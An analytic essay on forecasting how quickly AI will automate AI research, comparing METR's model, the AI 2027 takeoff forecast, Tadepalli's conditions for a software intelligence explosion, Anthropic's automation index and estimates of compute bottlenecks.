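Effective compute is C × S, E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The curve approaches 100 percent without reaching it, and near the top, each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, the same fraction of the remaining work is automated. METR chose the curve because it is simple and this behaviour seems intuitively right.

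A rough calculation shows where the forecast comes from. METR assumes that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026. Starting from the midpoint, f/(1 − f) has to rise 165-fold, from 0.6 to 99, to reach 99 percent automation. At the midpoint of METR's range for 1/v, which is 1.5 to 4.2, that requires about two million times as much effective compute. METR has software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, a two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model also accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, help from automation, and slower growth in computing power after 2029. Its median date is in 2032 (late 2032 in the summary, mid-2032 in the detailed results).

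In METR's forecast, the human-only share of AI research shrinks by almost half every year, more than ten times as fast as in Jones and Tonetti's fast version. This faster decline explains most of the difference between the two forecasts, though METR's assumption about substitution is stricter.

If the human-only share were frozen at its January 2026 level, labour per remaining task in mid-2032 would be about one-sixtieth of what METR predicts. Research output would fall much less, to 24 to 67 percent of the forecast, because computing power would still be growing.

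METR's date for 99 percent automation is most sensitive to v and β, and METR calculates that both would have to be unfavourable to push it beyond 2036. Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses. There is also no good way to test the model on the past, since AI did very little of this research before 2025.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progressing from automating code to superintelligence within about a year. To explain that speed, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) first estimates how long each step would take if only people did the research, with a fixed staff, fixed hardware and no help from the new AI systems. It then divides that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI. It does not use an equation for the human-only share.

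The starting point is a superhuman coder, which can do the best human engineer's coding much faster and more cheaply. It is assumed to arrive in March 2027. The next stage is a superhuman researcher, which can do the best human researcher's whole job. Then come a superintelligent researcher, which is far better than any person at AI research, and a superintelligence, which is far better than any person at every cognitive task.

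| Step | Time with human researchers only | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The calendar times are shorter than a division by the first multiplier would give, because the multiplier keeps rising during each step. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal part of the work, from m₁ to m₂, then a step that would take people T years takes

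T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the second step this is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.3, or 0.3 years. (The first step comes out slightly shorter than the formula gives, because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.)

The forecast fits 118 years of human research into less than one year. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the forecast's estimate for a superhuman coder working under human researchers, the same work would take almost 24 years. The fast takeoff therefore depends on AI taking over the rest of the job, which the forecast assumes will happen within months.

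The multiplier of 5 already accounts for the slower steps in research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the fivefold gain comes from reorganising the work, for example by concentrating computing power on one project at a time or stopping failed experiments early.

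They also answer the objection from Amdahl's law, that if AI cannot speed up a task taking 10 percent of researchers' time, research can become at most ten times as fast. Suppose that running experiments takes half of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed it up. Research could still become more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments, because each discovery would take fewer of them. This is a good reply to a forecast that assumes every discovery needs a fixed amount of each task. It works only if there is much room to choose better experiments, and the evidence for that is thin. In a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff chose experiments as well as its best researcher than if they were all average at it. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate far beyond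 these eight answers when they say they think AI could eventually gain a factor of at least 1,000 from better choices alone.

The forecast is highly uncertain. Its 80 percent interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years of human research to a million years, and its interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. One method put the superhuman researcher's multiplier at 417, which was rejected as too high, and two survey-based methods put it at 26 and 24.

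In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later, with a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder instead of 2027 or 2028. The main reason was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which is a concession to the weak-links argument. Lifland also became less confident of a fast takeoff after that point. The original median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about a year, but Lifland now gave a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within one year and 60 percent within three.

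A few months later, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a slightly different milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the new model, the human-only share still reaches zero. METR points out that the model's curve for coding automation levels off at 105 percent by default, so it passes 100 percent at a finite level of capability.

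### Tadepalli's two conditions

In METR's model, the share of work that only humans can do never reaches zero, but the AI 2027 forecast depends on it doing so. Tadepalli shows that a takeoff can happen without full automation, and calculates how fast the human-only share would have to shrink. Takeoff here means that AI progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips, Z. Tadepalli calls this a software intelligence explosion.

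Older models add up all researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that in such a model some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a weak AI system cannot make up for the tasks it is unable to do by running more copies. It has three basic equations:

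growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = c × Z × A^η

The first equation is Aghion and colleagues' equation with two additions. The constant δ sets the overall pace, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for some researchers making the same discovery when many work at once. In the second equation, α is the automated share and 1 − α is the human-only share, which falls as AI improves. The exponent μ sets how quickly it falls. In the third equation, X is AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. Better AI gets more work out of the same chips, and η determines how much more. The constant c sets the units.

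People and AI together then produce

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, R is simply L + X.

AI progress keeps accelerating if and only if both of these hold:

λμ / (1 − σ) > β

λη > β

In Aghion and colleagues' model, automation proceeds at a rate that doesn't depend on AI progress, so a steady rate gives steady growth. In models of AI takeoff, AI progress reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do, which makes further progress faster. This loop speeds up if each improvement in AI raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement, and fades otherwise.

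### Why the share can stay above zero

The first condition comes from the ceiling, L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), which rises as the human-only share falls, while β raises the amount of research needed. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the difficulty of ideas, growth must eventually slow, however cheap AI labour becomes.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5. Each doubling of technology doubles the research needed to keep growth steady. The ceiling keeps up only if the human-only share shrinks by at least 29 percent with each doubling. The table starts with a share of 10 percent and shows three cases after ten doublings, when ideas are 1,024 times as hard to find.

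| Change in human-only share per doubling | Share after ten doublings | Ceiling compared with the start | Growth rate at the ceiling compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1× | 0.001× |
| Shrinks by 20% | 1.1% | 87× | 0.08× |
| Shrinks by 40% | 0.06% | 27,000× | 27× |

People still do some of the research in all three cases. If their share of the tasks shrinks by 20 percent per doubling, growth eventually slows, although machines by then do almost 99 percent of the tasks. At 40 percent per doubling, growth speeds up even though people always do some of the tasks. A forecaster who asks only whether AI will ever do all the research would miss this speedup.

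The share has to shrink less when substitution is easier. With each doubling of technology, it has to fall by more than half at σ = 0, but by 16 percent at σ = 0.75.

In METR's model, AI labour is never scarce, so only the first condition matters. METR's a takes the place of λ, v takes the place of μ, and σ is zero, so the condition becomes a × v > β. The highest values METR allows for a and v give a product of 0.23, and the lowest value for β is 0.3, so none of its simulations can produce self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa similarly says that growth in the model cannot accelerate indefinitely unless growth in its inputs does. The simulations still reach 99 percent automation because companies keep adding staff and computing power, so the model predicts almost complete automation without predicting a takeoff.

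### Why AI labour must also get cheaper

The second condition is about how much work AI can do. Automating a task gives existing AI workers something else to do but does not create new ones.

In the earlier example, a laboratory has ten technicians and machine labour equivalent to fifty more. If σ is 0.5 and the machines can do half of the tasks, the laboratory produces as much as 33 technicians would. If they can do 80 percent, it produces almost as much as 60 would, and at 83 percent it reaches 60. Output stays there if the machines become able to do more tasks, because their labour is then spread so thinly that people have to go back and help with the automated ones.

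With a fixed number of chips, AI labour grows only when each chip does more useful work. Tadepalli compares this to population growth among researchers. If AI improves but its workforce does not grow, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, even when AI can do nearly everything. If the workforce grows too slowly, the slowdown comes later. With λ and β at 1, AI labour must more than double each time technology doubles.

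A forecaster who assumes the human-only share stays fixed can therefore predict too little growth, while one who looks only at what AI can do can predict too much. The slower of the two kinds of progress determines the long-run outcome. On Tadepalli's central estimates, both conditions currently hold, but the condition for AI labour barely does.

The model omits two factors that could change its result in opposite directions. It doesn't include the computing power needed to test ideas, so a shortage of it cannot slow research. It also treats AI that chooses experiments better than any person as merely cheaper labour on that task. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, better choices also raise the value of all the other work and are the main source of the later speed-ups.

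### If the last tasks are the hardest

Both METR and Tadepalli assume that each improvement in AI automates about the same fraction of the remaining work. The obvious objection is that AI automates the easy tasks first, and the rest may be so much harder that the share of work only humans can do falls quickly for a while and then stops falling.

Tadepalli supports the assumption with an argument about task length. Research tasks range from minutes to months, and AI can do those up to its time horizon. If half of all research time goes to tasks longer than a week, a quarter to tasks longer than two weeks, an eighth to tasks longer than four, and so on, then each doubling of the time horizon halves the work left to humans. Their share therefore falls steadily, even though the remaining tasks are always the longest and hardest.

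This works only if tasks are hard for AI because they are long. Some short tasks may stay with people for other reasons, perhaps because nobody can check the result quickly or because a company wants a person to make the decision. If such tasks make up 1 percent of research, a longer time horizon will not remove them, and the first condition must eventually fail.

A permanent floor of this kind rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large acceleration first. Suppose the human-only share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and stays there, with λ and β at 1. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research rises 100-fold, and if AI labour is plentiful enough to reach it, technology can improve 100-fold before growth falls back to its starting rate. At σ = 0, the factor is only 10. The objection is therefore much stronger if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and a forecaster needs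 to state the floor's size as well as its existence.

Past predictions of a floor give the objection little support. In 1964, an AT&T executive expected some operator jobs to last, but most of those disappeared too. That took decades, however, and even a ten-year floor would greatly affect a forecast of takeoff within one or two years.

The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay with people, such as rewiring a renovated building, are also rare in AI research. More plausible permanent weak links are choosing which problems to work on and judging whether the results matter, where feedback is slow and AI has few clear results to learn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these tasks are harder to automate than coding, but they expect AI to far surpass people at them, and on their view this is the main cause of the takeoff. If AI gets stuck at these tasks instead, the floor could be well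 above 1 percent.

The objection can be tested before the human-only share of tasks reaches its floor. If the remaining tasks are getting disproportionately harder, each further improvement in AI should automate a smaller fraction of them, and repeated measurements of the share would show this. Spending on researchers would be a poor substitute for those measurements, because it could stay high even if people did few of the tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations of the whole economy, machines take over nearly every task, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because of the Baumol effect.

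## How much AI research still needs people

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed measurement so far of how much of its research AI does and how much people still do. Earlier figures measured related quantities, such as how much code Claude writes and how much faster staff think they work. All of them show the human role shrinking, but the apparent pace varies widely because they measure different things.

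### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and the 378 most specific are the basic task categories. Claude then studied how staff do these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

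The ratings use a six-level scale from Epoch AI, similar to the one for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part. In the middle of the scale, AI assists people or collaborates with them. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. At AL5, people don't need to intervene.

In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work and led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work fully autonomously. The share it led was 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, and below 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. Almost all of the increase came in the five months between March and August.

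Each of these percentages suggests a different value for the human-only share, though none of them is that share. The table applies the ceiling formula to three readings of the index.

| What counts as automated | Automated share | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fully autonomous work | 0% | 1× | 1× |
| Work that Claude leads | 26% | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| Work on which Claude at least collaborates | 90% | 10× | 370× |

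The first reading is too strict because supervising a task usually takes less time than doing it, and the last is too generous because people still do part of the work when Claude only collaborates. To narrow the range, a forecaster would need to know how many hours of human work each task still takes, which the level of automation doesn't measure.

The human hours still needed can be few. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Each week, monitoring software flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for a closer look, and only about 50 of them reached a human reviewer.

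The pace of change is even harder to estimate from the index. Suppose the share of work that Claude does not lead is a proxy for the human-only share. It fell from 99 percent in March to 74 percent in August. If it keeps shrinking by the same fraction each month, it will reach 1 percent in October 2032, close to the median date in METR's simple model. But that model uses an S-shaped curve, and an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 1 percent in April 2027. A forecaster can't tell which curve is right from two measurements five months apart.

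The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just below AL4 in March, a small improvement would have been enough to bring a lot of them up to AL4.

Claude produced most of the index's ratings, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it misclassifies collaboration as leadership. Anthropic's other measurements that use Claude as a judge have the same weakness. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. The sample could also leave out some human work, since a researcher who spends an afternoon deciding what to study next may not write any of it down.

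### Code, surveys and trials

Anthropic and METR have also published several estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's work.

| Measure | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output | March 2026 | 4 times their output without AI |
| Anthropic's public judgement of its research speed | August 2026 | Less than 2 times the speed without AI |
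| METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improve | October 2026 | About 2 times the earlier pace |

The figure for code is the largest and the least informative about research. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their quality. Claude, which writes more than 80 percent of the new code, also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The company would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of work.

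Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects people would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra jobs like the 800 fixes. But respondents had to imagine doing their current work without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat smaller.

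METR has criticised Anthropic for relying on surveys of staff. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR pointed out that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

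METR's randomised trials measure AI's effect on developers' speed instead of relying on guesses. METR (2026) reported that early-2025 models slowed developers down and newer ones seemed to speed them up, but some developers would not work without AI, so the later trial lost participants and tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some developers off. It thinks the losses affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the result is still useful as a lower bound. However, the trials timed developers on separate pieces of software work, and AI could speed up that work a lot while speeding up research much less.

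Anthropic's overall judgement was more cautious than its staff's. In its August 2026 risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

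A fourfold gain in personal output and a twofold gain in research speed can both be true, because research also depends on computing power. In METR's simple model, four times as much labour makes research between 1.15 and 1.6 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The actual speed-up appears to be larger, possibly because AI was helping staff more by October than it did in March, or because labour matters more than the model assumes.

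### How fast Anthropic's models improve

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which measured the pace of progress directly instead of asking how productive people felt. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

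The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

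METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

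People were still doing or directing the most important research during this time. According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. On its own, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". This fits the index, in which no work had reached AL5.

Whether the speedup is just under or just over twofold matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra,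 who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What time horizons imply

The time horizon is another way to estimate how fast the human-only share is falling. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's early-2026 revision, calculates that by then they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. The slowdown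 had not appeared by November, when METR's figure was still 3.6 months.

The faster trend may have started for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of capability. Three were best fit by one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times as fast, for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. Developers introduced several changes at about the same time as reasoning, so a new way of training and running models could explain much of the acceleration.

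Tadepalli's argument about task length turns horizons into a human-only share. If the share of tasks longer than h hours is proportional to h^(−k), and AI can do every task up to its horizon, then

human-only share after n doublings = starting share × 2^(−kn)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the share falls within a year to a tenth of its starting level if k = 1, as in the earlier example, and to about a third if k = 0.5. Both declines are faster than the one in METR's simple model, where the share roughly halves each year.

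This calculation probably overstates the decline. A model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so someone has to notice the failures and redo the work. The horizon is also measured on tasks with checkable answers, and performance on those may not predict performance on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation gave six leading models real tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

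Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in early 2028. The two dates are close, but they rely on similar trends, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

### Nine percent where fifteen is needed

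Cotra points out that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Researchers have tried in two papers to calculate whether it would compound without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback from better algorithms into a direct effect, which is usually discouraging because ideas get harder to find, and an indirect effect through more capable AI. Measuring every effect as an elasticity, progress sustains its own acceleration if

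direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

By one calculation from existing data, AI progress can keep its pace without more staff or computing power if each extra point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimated gain since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent per point. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times needed. Progress would then slow down unless companies kept adding staff or computing power.

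This "back-of-the-envelope calculation" rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers. A hypothetical example shows how much that matters. If output grows fourfold while models gain 16 points, output grows 9 percent per point. If output really only doubled over the same 16 points, it grew 4.4 percent per point. But if the fourfold growth took only 10 points, output grew 15 percent per point, enough to meet the condition.

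The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the gain was rising, so the recent gain could be well above it. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are approaching the threshold.

### Tadepalli's simulations

Tadepalli tests separately whether the human-only share shrinks fast enough and whether the supply of AI labour grows fast enough, the two conditions from the previous section. For each, he calculates a return, which is how many times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above 1 meets the condition.

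| Condition | Quantity that must double | Central estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only share | The ceiling on research set by human tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| AI labour | The amount of research work AI can supply | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

At the central estimates, doubling cumulative research raises the human ceiling about elevenfold but the supply of AI labour only 2.1-fold, so people are not the main constraint in this calibration. Each simulation picks a random value for every input from its range of estimates. The return on AI labour was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and both conditions held in 49 percent.

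That 49 percent depends mostly on the rate at which AI gets more work out of the same chips. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

In an analysis that assumes full automation, Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates of the return on research effort, from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The size of the return matters even when it is above 1. In Tadepalli's model, if AI labour is the tighter constraint, each doubling of cumulative research eventually multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2^(r − 1), where r is the return. Each doubling therefore raises the growth rate by 5 percent if r is 1.07 and by 87 percent if r is 1.9. Both count as self-sustaining acceleration, but at 1.07 it would begin very gently.

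### Why these are not probabilities of takeoff

Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent is a comparison of a rough estimate of today's feedback with the amount needed, and it would have to rise by two-thirds to reach the threshold. It is not the probability of that rise, and it can't be used to predict when the rise might happen.

Tadepalli's 49 percent is the share of simulations that meet two conditions. It assumes his model is correct, so it is not an overall probability. The simulations vary the model's inputs but not its structure. In every simulation, the human-only share keeps shrinking at a steady rate as technology improves, without ever reaching a permanent floor. The simulations also leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training. Adding these possibilities would lower the figure.

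Other omitted factors would make rapid progress more likely. Both papers examine what would happen if companies stopped adding people and chips, but companies are quickly adding both. AI progress could speed up a great deal over several years without ever becoming self-sustaining. Laws or company policies could also slow it down after the technical conditions were met.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress is heading in the long run. A process whose feedback is too weak now can still meet Tadepalli's conditions, because AI contributes more as it takes over more of the work.

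News of faster automation changes some forecasts more than others. After reading METR's assessment, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) expected AI to automate all of AI research much sooner than before, but he became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He found strong evidence in the assessment that more capable models supply much more research labour, but weaker evidence about how much progress that labour would produce.

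### Choosing what to work on

Deciding which problems to study is the part of AI research most likely to stay with people for a long time. AI is already far ahead of people when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals for itself.

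The evidence is best for small choices. The 129 moments in which a Claude judge compared models' suggestions with researchers' decisions all concerned the next step in an investigation already under way. A model that handles these choices well could run more of a project unsupervised once someone has decided that the project is worth doing.

In an experiment from April 2026, agents running on Claude were given an open question in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. The score was 0 percent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

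The agents had far more working time than the researchers, so the comparison was not equal. People had also chosen the problem and a way to score it, which gave the agents quick feedback that most research lacks. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a researcher with good judgement might have seen earlier that it would not.

Chan and colleagues mention two more results in AI's favor. In some situations, AI predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. An automated system also generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Models have also failed to design useful AI tests for METR, a task that requires deciding what is worth measuring. None of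 this evidence covers the largest choices, such as which line of research a company should spend a year on.

Anthropic argues that these choices may matter less than researchers think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company also suspects that research taste is an ordinary skill that AI will learn, as it learned to explain jokes, but admits that nobody knows whether current training methods can teach it.

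The argument about incremental progress is stronger for the next few years than for the long run. A company can keep improving a known method for a long time, but if it never finds the next method, it will eventually run short of improvements to make. The comparison with jokes is weak evidence, because developers had millions of examples of human humour to train on but have few records of good and bad choices of research problem.

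Research could become much faster even if people always set its direction. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. At 9 percent, the ceiling with σ = 0 is 11 times the output without automation, well above the doubling that METR measured. That ceiling assumes that the time spent on direction per unit of research stays the same. The time could grow, as UK radiologists' time in meetings did, if AI produces many more results for people to interpret before they choose the next problem. It could also shrink if running an experiment becomes easier than arguing about whether to run it.

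Chan and colleagues note that there is no data on which research tasks are likely to remain difficult to automate, or how much they would slow the rest. Anthropic's 378 categories could provide some. If the categories that involve choosing problems stay at AL1 or AL2 while most others reach AL4, forecasters would have their first direct evidence of a lasting human bottleneck. If those categories rise as fast as the rest, forecasters would need another reason to assume that people will keep doing that work.

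## Computing power as the next limit

If AI takes over researchers' current work, progress will speed up only until something else runs short. Suppose a company's staff can prepare 100 experiments a week and its chips can run 150. With AI, the company can prepare 10,000, but its chips can still run only 150. Unless it picks better experiments, its research becomes 1.5 times as fast, not 100 times. Its chips are now the limit instead of its staff, much as faster scan reading would leave San Francisco's hospitals short of technologists.

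### Why testing ideas takes computing power

AI researchers can rarely work out in advance whether a new design or training method will help, so they usually train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. The computing power they use for this is called experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other preliminary runs.

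Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. It quotes a researcher working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

Researchers would be even less scarce after automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. But every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

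Extra labour can save some computing power, for example through better-chosen experiments on smaller models. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used to train each company's models.

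If companies keep their costs down, they respond to cheaper chips by using more computing power per employee. With K for research compute, H for staff, w for the wage and r for the price of compute,

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

As compute gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu found that σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

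They then tried the assumption that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the largest models, so that experiments have to grow as those models do. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

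The table shows both estimates and some of Whitfill and Wu's checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data used | σ, any compute counts | σ, experiments grow with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

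The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so experiments at nearly that scale cost more. Companies still paid for these experiments, as they would if they had no substitute.

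### Why the choice reverses the conclusion

Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI could do everything a human researcher does. As in the earlier models, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight in research must exceed β.
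- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas must get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone could then produce an acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore possible if σ is 2.58 but practically ruled out if σ is near zero.

The requirement is hard to meet even when σ = 1. Chan and colleagues cite values of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, so labour would need between 53 and 83 percent of the weight. METR's simple model gives it at most 35 percent. The cited values may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on new chips.

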